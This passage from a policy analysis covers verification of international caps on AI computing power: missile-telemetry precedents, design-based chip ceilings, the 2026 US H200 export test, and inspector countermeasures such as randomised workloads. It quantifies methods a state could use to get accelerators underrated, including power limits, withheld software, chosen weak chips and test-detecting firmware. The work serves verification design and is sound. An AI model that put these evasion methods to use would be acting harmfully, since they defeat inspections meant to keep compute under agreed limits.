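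The Soviet Union would not publish the specifications, so the American case relied on observing test flights and intercepting telemetry, which Soviet engineers had increasingly been encrypting. *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* describes encoded signals from a test of another missile, the SS-18, during the SALT II negotiations. Robinson reported in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* that Soviet engineers were also developing a way to record the data on board and parachute the tapes to earth, which would leave no signal to intercept.

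SALT II banned encryption only when it interfered with checking compliance, and the two sides never agreed on when it did. *SALT Shakers*, another press article, gives two reasons for the vague wording. Both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and a more specific rule would have forced the United States to reveal which signals it could intercept. An accelerator inspector could face the same dilemma, since a precise complaint about a suspicious result may reveal to the host how the inspector spotted it.

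Encryption certainly made the American estimates less reliable, which helped the Soviet Union whether or not the SS-25 broke the rules. But it did not prove that the Soviet Union was hiding a violation. Armies keep the details of new weapons secret for many reasons, and some of the Americans making the accusation had aims of their own. Pike and Rich (1984), who examined the charges for the Federation of American Scientists, noted that Senate conservatives had demanded the government's report on Soviet violations as evidence that arms control should be shelved.

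START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, dealt with the problem by requiring openness about missile tests. Article X (in Equipo Nizkor's *START I*) required the side testing a missile to broadcast all its telemetry. With limited exceptions, it banned encryption, jamming and recording data in a capsule for later recovery. The testing side also had to hand over tapes of the signals, under procedures in the US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, along with the information needed to interpret them. American officials who found encryption outside the exceptions no longer had to show what it concealed, because the encryption itself was a violation.

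An agreement on computing power could treat performance records the same way. It could require the host to provide its chips' clock speeds, power draw and job logs in readable form, and count a gap in the records as a breach. These records would be harder to trust than missile tapes, because each side could check the tapes it received against signals its own antennas had picked up, while a chip's logs would come only from the host unless the inspector had separate instruments in the building.

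Missile engineers also needed the test results themselves. They would have learned little about whether a missile worked from a flight at deliberately reduced performance, so the Soviet Union had a strong reason to hide the data and a weak one to falsify the performance. A host doesn't need the results of a rating test. Its own training runs are more like missile flights, because its engineers need the chips to run fast and need accurate records of their speed.

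## What a slow test result proves

A throughput test proves that a chip can run at least as fast as the measured speed, but not that it can't run faster. Many things can slow a chip during a test, so a host that wants a low rating can slow it deliberately and hope the inspector accepts the result. A cap only works if chips are no faster than their ratings, so the inspector also needs evidence from outside the test. The best available evidence is an upper limit on the chip's speed, calculated from its design.

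### The argument step by step

Let R be the highest rate a chip could reach on a given kind of work, with the best software and settings its owner could use. Let r be the rate an inspector measures. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A chip that runs at rate r in a test can run at least that fast, so R ≥ r.
2. A run at rate r sets no upper limit on R. The chip may have run slowly because of a low clock speed, poor software or a host that wanted it to.
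3. To know that a state is under its cap, an inspector needs an upper limit on R for every chip, so that the limits can be added up and compared with the cap.
4. Throughput tests supply only lower limits, so they cannot show by themselves that a state is under its cap.

The first premise depends on the inspector timing the run, checking the answers and knowing which chip did the work. A driver that skips part of the job, as Nvidia's did in 3DMark03, can produce a measured rate that the chip never reached.

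The Honor Play illustrates the second premise. It ran almost twice as fast when it detected the public version of the benchmark as it did on the disguised version. A tester who saw only the disguised run would have been wrong to conclude that the phone could go no faster.

Tests are still useful for catching violations. Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents and the host has 120,000 identical chips. If each chip tests at 0.8 of an H100, the total is 96,000, which is under the cap, but the host may still be in violation because the chips may be able to run faster than they did in the test. If each tests at 0.9, the total is 108,000, and the host has broken the agreement whether or not the chips can run faster.

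Commercial benchmarks rarely need to prove that a chip can't run faster than its test result, because buyers want to know that it will run at least as fast as advertised. Emissions regulators did need to rule out behavior that the test didn't show. Volkswagen's laboratory results proved that its cars could run clean, and regulators took them as evidence that the cars would run clean on the road.

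### Whether better testing could close the gap

An inspector could bring expert engineers to tune the test software instead of accepting the host's. This would remove the host's easiest excuse and could make the test much faster, since the best attention kernel on Nvidia's B200 ran 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version. But better software only raises r, and it still runs on the host's firmware. If that firmware holds the clock at 60% of its maximum, even perfect software will do arithmetic at no more than 60% of the chip's full rate.

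Tuning works best on chips that many other people own. Patel and colleagues got about 720 trillion operations per second out of an H100 on plain matrix multiplication, so an inspector who got only 400 from an H100 would know to look for a reason. A chip that a state designs and keeps for itself has no such record, so the inspector's engineers could not tell how much faster it could run.

Repeating the test, or running many different tests, doesn't rule out a clock limit as the cause of a slow result. Repetition averages out random variation, but a clock limit slows every run. Fifty results may agree to within 1% because the limit was on for all of them.

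Inspectors need good evidence, not proof, but how good the evidence from a slow result is depends on how hard it is to cheat. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that the host is hiding fast chips and an 80% chance that the chips really are slow. If a cheating host can always produce a slow result, then seeing one should leave the inspector's estimate of cheating at 20%. If the test would catch half of all cheats, a slow result lowers the estimate to 11% (0.1 ÷ 0.9). More tests help only if a trick that fools one of them might fail on another.

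The best objection is that physics limits how fast any chip can go, since a chip has a certain number of multipliers and each can do only so many multiplications per second. This supplies the upper limit that a cap needs. However, the limit comes from knowing how the chip is built, so it supplements the throughput test, which still can't establish an upper limit by itself.

### Calculating a ceiling

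Nvidia's H200 has 528 units for multiplying blocks of numbers. Each can do 512 multiplications and 512 additions on 16-bit numbers per clock tick, and the advertised peak corresponds to a clock speed of 1.83 GHz:

528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

The chip also has to fetch its numbers from memory. 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second. The roofline model, a standard tool in computer engineering, combines the two limits:

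ceiling = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

The throughput ceiling rises with the number of operations per byte, then goes flat. For the H200, it flattens at about 206 operations per byte (989 ÷ 4.8).

| Work on one H200 | Operations per byte | Memory limit (trillion operations per second) | Ceiling (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
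| Generating text for one user | 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Generating text for 100 users at once | 100 | 480 | 480 |
| Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 tables | 2,731 | 13,107 | 989 |

When a language model writes text for one user, the chip fetches each two-byte parameter and does one multiplication and one addition with it, or one operation per byte. With 100 users at once, it can use each parameter 100 times per fetch. Both figures ignore the smaller amount of data for each user's conversation. Multiplying the two large tables takes about 1.1 trillion operations, but the chip has to move only 403 million bytes for the two tables and the result.

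A host could get a very low result without any trickery by proposing the one-user job as the rating test. The H200 cannot exceed 4.8 trillion operations per second on that job, about 0.5% of its peak. A cap should use the chip's peak rate, the flat part of the roofline, because the host can give its chips work with many operations per byte, which includes much of the work in training large models.

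### Why the ceiling is hard to push down

A rating calculated from a chip's design uses no measurements from a test run, so slowing the chip doesn't change it. To lower the rating, the host would have to lie about the design. This is harder to keep up than a deliberately slow test, because anyone who opens a chip can inspect the multipliers, and a single run above the declared maximum throughput would expose the lie.

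Clock speed is the least reliable input because an inspector can't determine it by examining the chip under a microscope. If the H200 could run at 2 GHz, its maximum throughput would be 1,081 trillion operations per second, 9% above the advertised figure. An inspector should use the highest clock speed the hardware can tolerate, which depends on voltage and cooling, and may have to guess on the high side.

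Power offers a rougher check, because a chip can't do more arithmetic than its electricity supply allows. But chips often do more work per watt at lower power. With a power limit of 400 watts, the Erlangen group's H100s did about 44% more training work per watt of the limit than they did with a limit of 700. An inspector who assumed that speed falls in proportion to power would have set the ceiling on their speed at 400 watts too low.

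The ceiling also applies to the arithmetic a chip performs rather than the results it produces. Strassen's method, published in 1969, multiplies large matrices by splitting them into blocks, and needs seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. A chip using it could finish up to 14% more work per multiplication at each level of splitting, but the extra additions and rounding errors usually make it unattractive.

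### What the ceiling gets wrong

A calculated ceiling overstates delivered throughput, often by a lot, and the proportion varies between chips. The MI300X fell much further short of its peak than the H100 did, so a cap based on ceilings would treat MI300X owners harshly. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, negotiators could largely solve the problem by setting the cap higher.

If negotiators scaled the ceiling down to a typical figure, it would no longer be an upper limit. For example, if the agreement rated every chip at 40% of its peak and a host's engineers reached 60%, the host would have 50% more computing power than its rating.

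A measured rate and a calculated ceiling are more useful together than separately. For the H100, R on matrix multiplication lies between 720 and 989 trillion, so it can be at most 37% above the measured rate. If a chip with the same ceiling reached only 400 trillion in the test, R could be almost two and a half times the measured rate. A low result therefore narrows the uncertainty much less than a high one. An inspector would be unwise to reduce a chip's rating because of a low result, since that would reward the host for producing one.

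### Units that are switched off

Counting multipliers is complicated because chips often contain more than they use. The full design behind the H100 and H200 has 576 multiplying units, but Nvidia sells both chips with 528 of them working. Manufacturing leaves tiny defects in many chips, so a maker that needs only 528 good units can sell chips it would otherwise have to throw away.

If all 576 units worked at 1.83 GHz, the ceiling would be 1,079 trillion operations per second, again 9% higher. The right figure depends, as with Biren's eighth link, on whether Nvidia disabled the other 48 permanently or only in firmware. If only the firmware disables them, an owner who controls it might be able to turn on the ones without defects.

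The gap could be much larger than 9%. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia's H20, a slower chip from the same generation made for China, is one-sixth as powerful as the H200. A state that makes its own chips could sell or declare a chip like the H20 while keeping the missing units ready for use.

The rating could count every unit that the maker has not permanently disabled, much as the American rule did with transfer rates. This would close the loophole, but it could be very unfair to the owner of an honestly reduced chip, who might have no access to the manufacturer's records. Undocumented units are a harder problem, because an inspector could find them only by examining the silicon or the design files, and would have to recognise what they were for.

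### Earlier export rules also calculated

Export officials have long relied on theoretical maximum performance to rate computers. In the 1990s the United States and its partners used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, so a 32-bit operation counted for two thirds of a 64-bit one.

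By the 2000s, US officials regarded CTP as a poor guide to modern computers, many of which were built from large numbers of ordinary processors. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. APP multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors of the kind used in specialised supercomputers and by 0.3 for other processors. An ordinary processor that could do four such operations per clock cycle at 3 GHz had a peak of 12 billion operations per second but an APP of 3.6 billion.

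Both figures were calculated from the design, so an exporter could work them out before building the machine, and two people with the same data would get the same answer. The APP weights also show that a calculated rating can be too low. A processor with a weight of 0.3 can easily beat its rating on a suitable program. This was tolerable for deciding which computers needed a licence, but under a cap the rating would underestimate what a state could do. TPP, the later measure for AI chips, has no such reduction.

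### The January 2026 test for chips going to China

The United States added a physical test to this system on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews licence applications to export chips such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China and Macau. The bureau previously presumed that it would refuse these applications, but it now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

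The exporter has to declare the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, rate of data exchange with other chips and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. It also has to explain any change in the specifications since the model went on sale or last shipped. Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chip's actual figures, except for power consumption, are "at or below" the declared ones. The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee.

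A limit should require a chip's TPP to be at or below the threshold, but a throughput test can't establish that it is. TPP is a theoretical peak, so a laboratory will normally measure something lower. The threshold of 21,000 corresponds to about 1,313 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. A chip that reaches 720 trillion in the laboratory may be an H200 or a much faster chip whose firmware slows it, which would help it pass.

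The laboratory can still compare the submitted chip with an H200 bought elsewhere, down to the markings and the silicon, because the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it came out. This would be a good way to catch more powerful chips shipped under false labels. But it relies on public knowledge of the H200, and an inspector would not have such knowledge of a chip that a state made only for itself.

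Two of the declarations would be worth copying into an agreement with a cap. The explanation of specification changes addresses the trick of altering a product without renaming it, as Nvidia did with the RTX 3060. Declared peak power could help detect an undemanding test, because a chip that should draw 700 watts at full speed but draws 400 in the laboratory is probably running below full speed. Oddly, the rule does not list power among the figures the laboratory must confirm. It also prescribes no test program, clock speed or sample size, so the laboratory decides how thoroughly to test.

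The exporter names the laboratory and presumably pays it, which could discourage the laboratory from reporting awkward findings. But the bureau can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, so the laboratory has some incentive to be careful.

### What the test is for, and how it has worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) states that the test is meant to verify the chips' "performance and security". *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a guide by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, similarly treats the test as a way to ensure that only chips within the technical limits leave the country.

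Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology give a financial reason for the test. H200s would otherwise go straight from Taiwan to China, and sending them through an American laboratory lets the United States charge a 25% tariff. The lawyers Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, also expected that chips arriving for the test would incur the tariff. Nvidia (2026) confirmed in its quarterly report to investors that the inspection requirement had this effect. The test may serve both to measure the chips and to collect the tariff, but the lack of a prescribed method is easier to understand if the tariff mattered at least as much as the measurement.

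For months there were hardly any licensed H200s in China to test. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy the chips, but none had been delivered. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China. Nvidia said the Chinese government had restricted the sales and it had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed. Those shipments made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July.

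According to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026), Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. On 18 November, Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had in fact sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation there, then stopped shipping them. By that date, the inspections had covered a substantial amount of hardware.

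There is little public evidence of how thorough the inspections were. Neither Nvidia nor the bureau seems to have named a laboratory or published a result, and no report of a failed shipment has surfaced. Every chip may have matched its declaration, which is likely enough for a well-known product from a company with a great deal to lose, but a superficial inspection would also have led to no reported failures. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. They described pressure on licensing staff, not on the laboratories, but it doesn't suggest that the agency was eager to find problems.

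## How a state could underperform in an accelerator rating test

Nobody has documented a case of a state or company slowing an AI accelerator to get it a lower rating. This is weak reassurance, because few have had a reason to try. No cap exists yet, and the American tests of chips bound for China began only in 2026. But engineers have published many measurements of how much an accelerator's speed varies for ordinary reasons, and an inspector can use these to estimate roughly how large a shortfall a host could blame on ordinary variation.

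### What a low rating is worth

Suppose the cap is 30 exaFLOP/s (30 million trillion operations per second) and a state's chips each perform 400 trillion operations per second on real work. With an honest rating, the state may hold 75,000 of them. If each chip performs only 300 trillion operations per second in the test, the state may hold 100,000, which can do 40 exaFLOP/s on real work, a third more than the agreement allows.

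In general, let C be the cap, R the speed a chip really delivers, and u the fraction by which the test understates it. The chip's rating is then (1 − u) × R, and:

number of chips allowed = C ÷ ((1 − u) × R)

true capacity = C ÷ (1 − u)

excess, as a share of the cap = u ÷ (1 − u)

In the example, the understatement u is 25%, so the excess is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 33%. Understating by 5% gains the host only 5.3%, but understating by 75% quadruples its capacity.

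The phone scandals give a sense of scale, but their figures need converting to fit the formula. UL's testers found the REDMAGIC 11 Pro up to 24% faster when it recognised the benchmark. They measured that gap from the slower run, so the excess is 24%. The slower run was 81% as fast as the faster one (1 ÷ 1.24), so u is 19%. The Honor Play's 91% gap likewise means an excess of 91% and a u of 48%. (Using 91% as u would give an excess of over 1,000%.) Accelerators with the same gaps would give the state 37.2 and 57.3 exaFLOP/s under the 30 exaFLOP/s cap. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because phones have quite different limits on heat and power.

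All of this assumes a measured rating, not a ceiling calculated from the chip's design.

### Choosing weak chips

Chips of the same model vary in speed because of small manufacturing differences and because some sit in hotter places. Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, ran identical matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 Nvidia chips in working data centres. The spread in speed ranged from 1.6% to 14%, depending on the hardware and where it was installed. *GEM* (2026) reports a similar range for chips generating text, from 1.4% for Amazon's Trainium to 15.9% for Nvidia's L40.

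If an inspector tests a sample and applies the result to the whole fleet, a host could offer its slowest chips. If the slowest and fastest chips differ by 14% and the average chip is near the middle, the sample would understate the fleet's performance by about 7%. Faulty chips could lower the result further, but they would look faulty.

A host could pick its slowest chips for the test with almost no effort. The *GEM* measurements show that the same chips stay slowest as the workload changes, so a host that monitors its fleet already knows which they are. Large operators have good reason to monitor their fleets, because in most large training runs every chip has to wait for the slowest one.

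Chance is a good innocent explanation for a small gap in speed between the tested chips and the rest. Golden and colleagues ran the same multiplication 1,000 times on a single typical chip and saw its speed vary by 1% to 6.5%. If the host had picked slow chips for the test, its own monitoring records would show that they were slower than the rest. Having the inspector choose the sample would remove most of the opportunity to do this.

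### Clock and power limits

An administrator can lower a chip's power limit with a command, and the firmware then reduces the clock speed to stay within it. The Erlangen tests measured this effect on H100s in training. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues at the same centre tested pure arithmetic in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026). They multiplied large matrices of 64-bit numbers on sixteen H100s and sixteen H200s, repeating the test 50 times on each chip at each power limit from 200 to 700 watts.

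The chip's speed closely tracked its clock rate. Above 500 watts, each extra 100 watts added only about 10% to its speed, so a chip limited to 500 watts kept roughly 83% of its full speed (1 ÷ 1.1²). If the rating understated the chip's speed by 17%, the host would have 21% more capacity than the cap allows.

Power limits affect some workloads far more than others. When a chip generates text for a few users, it spends most of its time waiting for memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that even the lowest limit tested had no measurable effect on this work. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips answered a single request at about 48 tokens per second under every limit from 400 to 600 watts, but at less than a third of that speed at 300 watts.

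An inspector can compare a chip's speed on memory-heavy work with its speed on arithmetic. If memory-heavy work runs at normal speed but arithmetic is slow, the chip is probably getting too little power or running at too low a clock speed, whereas bad software could slow down either kind of work.

Underperforming reduces the host's computing for a few hours. The usual excuses are a limited electricity supply or inadequate cooling, and both are often true. When Golden and colleagues recorded why a chip's clock speed had changed during one of their benchmarks, heat limits set in software accounted for 76% of the changes.

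Accelerators record their clock speed, power draw and reasons for slowing down, so an altered limit should leave a clear trace. However, Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that today's on-chip counters are accessible through firmware and manufacturers designed them for debugging rather than to resist tampering. An inspector would therefore also want a separate power meter.

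*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that power readings alone reveal little about how much computing a chip has done, because the operator controls the clock, the number format and the data. A reading far below the chip's normal draw is still a good reason to ask questions. Even an honestly declared power limit can mislead, since the H200s in the Erlangen study drew about 250 watts on memory-heavy work when their limit was 200.

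The length of the test also matters. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo et al., 2026) found that Nvidia's B200 runs 13–21% faster in its first few hundred milliseconds of full load, because it briefly exceeds its long-term power limit. If an inspector compared a long test with someone else's very short one, an honest host would seem to be hiding a sixth of the chip's speed. Training runs last for weeks, so the long test gives the fairer figure.

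### The numbers being multiplied

A chip's speed can depend on the values in the matrices it multiplies, even when the amount of arithmetic is the same. In 2024 the engineer Horace He pointed out that accelerators multiply predictable data faster than random data. Engineers working on the software that trains the Olmo language models found a much larger example by accident. They were comparing two ways of running the same calculation, and one seemed faster until they noticed that it was using whatever values were left in memory.

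*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports timing the same multiplications on Nvidia's B300 with different values. Replacing ordinary random numbers with zeros cut the time for a group of eight multiplications by 39%, a 64% increase in speed, and the time for a single large one by 21%, a 27% increase in speed.

The likely reason is that predictable data takes less energy to process. Circuits use energy when a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back, and predictable data causes fewer changes. Liu and colleagues show that once a chip is at its power limit, the time a calculation takes is roughly the energy it needs divided by that limit, so a calculation that needs less energy finishes sooner.

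Other measurements fit this explanation. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) found that changing only the input values changed an A100's power draw by up to 67%, although its speed differed by only about 4%. Ujeniya and colleagues saw differences of up to 100 watts between constant and random data. But the B300 test timed each case only five times and didn't record power or clock speed, so it can't confirm the cause.

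Choosing the test data is a poor way to get a low rating. Easy data makes a chip faster, so a host could slow it only by asking for harder data than real work involves. But the parameters of a real model already look fairly random. In the B300 test, switching from one kind of random numbers to another reduced speed by just 2% for the group of multiplications and 4% for the single one.

A false accusation is the bigger danger. If the inspector's reference figure came from a test whose input data was all zeros, a chip that the state had not slowed down could look 39% too slow when running on realistic data. The agreement should therefore specify the input data as well as the program.

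### Withheld software

A host can run the test with decent public software and keep its best software for its own work. The difference can be considerable even on Nvidia's chips, which have the most mature software. Liu and colleagues wrote matrix multiplication routines that used less energy moving data around the chip. On the H100 NVL, these ran 17% faster than the routines that PyTorch, a widely used AI programming framework, selects by default, and 7% faster than the best in Nvidia's own library, which the researchers found by trying every option for each matrix size. On the B200, the gain over Nvidia's best was 5%.

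A host with such routines could therefore understate its chips' performance by about 15% if it tested them with PyTorch's defaults, or by 5–6% if the inspector required Nvidia's best routines. The gap could be much wider on less familiar chips, as the earlier comparisons of Triton with hand-tuned software suggest. To hold back the faster software, the host would only need to keep two versions.

Running poor software is also the easiest method to excuse. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of several makers' accelerators, concludes that poor software severely limits their practical use. *AI Application Benchmarking* links the MI300X's disappointing training speed to immature software, and reports that AMD's framework often needed up to 15 minutes to start training.

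Blaming software should become less credible as a chip gets older, though. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that after Meta reworked its software for AMD's newer MI350X, the chip averaged 101.2% of the B200's training speed on ten of Meta's production recommendation models. A host with good engineers and two years' experience of a chip can't plausibly blame software for a large shortfall. *The xPU-athalon* adds that language models can now write optimised routines much faster than human engineers can, which would help an inspector produce fast test software for an unfamiliar chip.

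The fast software leaves evidence, because the host's job records show when it ran and the engineers who wrote it know how fast it is.

### A badly arranged cluster

If the agreement rates whole clusters, the host can misconfigure many more settings. Golden and colleagues studied a training cluster with one chip stuck at a low clock speed. Putting that chip at the worst stage of the calculation instead of the best lengthened the slow training steps by up to 11 percentage points, which would understate the cluster's rating by about 10%. As mentioned earlier, scattering a job at random across the machines can lower the rating far more.

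The method of dividing training across chips also matters. The 2026 review *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* describes a study in which MI300X chips held clock speeds about 20% higher with the newer version of a common method than with the older one. A host could use the older version and truthfully say that many people still use it.

Even how a calculation is divided within one chip can affect its speed. The Olmo engineers split one large multiplication into four or eight narrower ones without changing the arithmetic or the answer. The split versions ran at only 58–65% of the original speed with small batches of data, and at about 95% with medium batches.

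A slow result has many possible innocent explanations, because the speed of large clusters is unpredictable even when everyone wants them to be fast. In one production run on more than 64,000 chips, a slow training step took 12% longer than a typical one. In separate tests on H200s, the slowest exchanges of data between machines took up to about ten times as long as the average. However, rearranging a cluster takes more of the host's time than changing a power limit, and the arrangement is hard to hide because job placement and network settings are recorded. An inspector can also test a single chip and measure how much speed per chip is lost when thousands work together.

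### How modest shortfalls add up

The table applies the measurements above to the 30 exaFLOP/s cap. They come from different chips and workloads, so they only indicate scale.

| Method | Understatement (u) | Excess over the cap | True capacity (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the slow end of a 14% spread | 7% | 8% | 32.3 |
| Power limit of 500 watts instead of 700 | 17% | 21% | 36.3 |
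| PyTorch's default routines instead of the best available | 15% | 17% | 35.2 |
| One slow chip in the worst place | 10% | 11% | 33.4 |

If the effects were independent, a host that used all four would show about 59% of its real speed and hold 51 exaFLOP/s, or 70% more than the cap. The effects would probably overlap somewhat. For example, inefficient cluster software leaves chips idle, and idle chips are less likely to reach a power limit. Still, each shortfall has an ordinary excuse, and an inspector who accepted each one separately could badly misjudge the total. It would be safer to set one allowance for the combined shortfall and require an explanation for anything beyond it.

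### When the chip has to recognise the test

The methods described so far work without test detection, as long as the host controls the setup and knows when the inspector is coming.

The host loses this control if the inspector chooses the chips, resets their limits and brings the test software. A slowdown would then have to come from a mechanism that detects the test by itself, like the software in Volkswagen's cars. Its designer could choose the size of the slowdown, but a host would have reason to keep it moderate, because inspectors would look much more closely at a chip that ran at a fifth of its expected speed.

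Software can recognise a workload from its behaviour. According to Ansari, researchers have trained classifiers that use signs such as power draw and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. These classifiers were meant to help inspectors, and they worked with operators who weren't trying to fool them. A hidden detector would instead have to distinguish the inspector's test from the host's own training, which would be harder the more closely the test resembled that training.

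If the host's detector missed 5% of tests, and each miss was independent, an inspector who ran 20 tests would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one run at full speed (1 − 0.95²⁰), which would prove that the chip was faster than its rating. If the detector mistook ordinary work for a test, it would slow the host's own work. Volkswagen's engineers suspected a similar error, in which their detector kept cars in test mode on the road.

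The host could blame the low score on a fault in the chip's heat protection or an optimisation that failed to switch on for unfamiliar programs. The second excuse would be believable, given that Nvidia's software treats a program differently if its name contains "cutlass". But the mechanism for slowing the chip would remain in the firmware or the chip between inspections, where an expert might find it, whereas a lowered power limit would be gone once staff restored the normal one.

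It also matters who makes the chips, because a state with its own chip industry could ask the manufacturer to help it underperform, while a state that imports chips would have to get a foreign manufacturer's help or break into the firmware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a vendor might collude with the state under inspection, especially if both are from the same country. They suggest estimating a chip's peak speed independently, by comparing it with known chips or by removing its layers and scanning the circuits.

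### Why a state might not do it

One deterrent is the number of people involved, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues list who would probably know if a state secretly misused a declared data centre: the officials who ordered it, the engineers who used the extra computing power, the specialists who deceived the inspectors and the staff who ran the site. The pool of specialists who could tamper with the hardware itself is small. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Inspectors might be able to offer most of the leading ones a safe way to report a violation.

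Whistleblowers are less likely to expose the simpler methods. Lowering a power limit for an afternoon takes one administrator and a manager, and others at the site could easily mistake it for maintenance. Volkswagen kept its emissions cheating secret for years even though several engineers had objected. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. An agreement could make exposure more likely by ensuring that engineers at the site know their chips' official ratings. Anyone who trained a model there could then notice that the chips were much faster than their ratings.

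The host would also have to alter or explain every log that showed a changed limit, a different software version or a job that ran faster than the rating allowed, and do so again after each update. Nvidia's mining limiter failed because the company released one wrong driver. A host would need to avoid a similar mistake for as long as the agreement lasted.

If a state sells its chips or rents out time on them, its customers need true figures and would measure the speed themselves, so an official rating that was too low would soon look odd. There is no such check on a chip that a state builds only for its own use.

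Finally, a state that wants more computing power than its cap allows could hide chips instead of underperforming in the test. In the example, the low rating gained the state 25,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Three small sites might hold the same 25,000 chips undetected. The state could draw on the hundreds of thousands to millions of leading AI chips, out of 20.2 million worldwide, that have no publicly known owner.

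Hiding chips also has drawbacks. The state would need to get them without the inspectors noticing, which would be hard if the agreement tracked new chips from the factory. Chips spread over several small sites are also less useful for one large training run than chips in one well-connected building. And if inspectors found an undeclared site, the state would have no good excuse, whereas it could blame a slow test on heat or unfinished software. A state that already had spare chips might well prefer to hide them, but one whose chips were all in declared buildings would find a low rating more attractive. The easiest way to get a low rating would be to control the test's setup, which wouldn't require building a test detector into the chip.

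## Randomised and disguised test workloads

A chip that slows down only for rating tests needs a cue to detect them, and the inspector can remove many cues by changing the test. Car regulators did this after the Volkswagen scandal and soon caught another manufacturer. Researchers have also tried it on instruments for nuclear arms control. Changing the test works well against a chip that detects one particular test, but not against a chip that is slow throughout the inspection or fast only on its owner's work.

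### What an inspector can change

Besides disguising a known test, as phone reviewers do, an inspector can use a randomised workload, drawing its content by chance shortly before it runs so that nobody can prepare for it. An accelerator test has at least seven features that an inspector could vary:

| What changes | Cue it removes | Product that reacted to a similar cue |
|---|---|---|
| Names of programs and kernels | A list of test names | MediaTek's phone chips |
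| Contents of the program file | A checksum | Intel's Binary Optimization Tool |
| Matrix sizes | A list of standard sizes | Samsung's televisions |
| Number format | A rule that slows only, say, 16-bit work | None known |
| Input data | Known values or stored answers | Intel's compiler, according to SPEC |
| Order of tasks | A memorised sequence | Volkswagen's distance curves |
| Length and starting time | A timer or clock | Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesels |

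An inspector can create a huge number of tests by varying matrix sizes alone. Multiplying two matrices involves three lengths. If the inspector draws each from the multiples of 128 between 2,048 and 16,384, there are 113 choices per length and about 1.4 million combinations (113³), too many for any host to tune its firmware for each one.

A detector could still recognise randomised tests by what they have in common. A chip that only multiplies matrices for ten minutes is probably under test, because real training also involves loading data, exchanging results with other chips and saving progress. An inspector would do better to run realistic training jobs, randomly varying the number of layers in the model, their width and the amount of data in each step.

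Some workload changes, such as a different number format or more predictable input data, also affect a chip's speed. The inspector therefore needs to know how large an effect to expect from each change before treating a gap as suspicious.

### The EPA's secret driving tests

On 25 September 2015, a week after the EPA accused Volkswagen, the agency's compliance director wrote to all carmakers. The letter, Bunker (2015), *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, warned them to expect tests on top of the standard cycles. The EPA would look for defeat devices using any driving cycles and conditions that a driver could reasonably expect to meet in normal use. Its regulations already allowed this.

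The letter didn't describe the new tests. Chris Grundler, who ran the EPA's transportation office, told reporters that the agency would not describe the tests to carmakers because "They don't need to know" (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*). Another official later spoke of "the unpredictable EPA" (Popular Science, *EPA Has 'Long List' Of Questions About New VW Software*).

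Daly and Krisher (2015), in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, report that before this change the EPA had tested passenger cars only on dynamometers and had reserved road tests for heavy trucks. Grundler defended this practice by saying that diesel cars produced far less than 1% of the NOx and other pollutants from vehicles.

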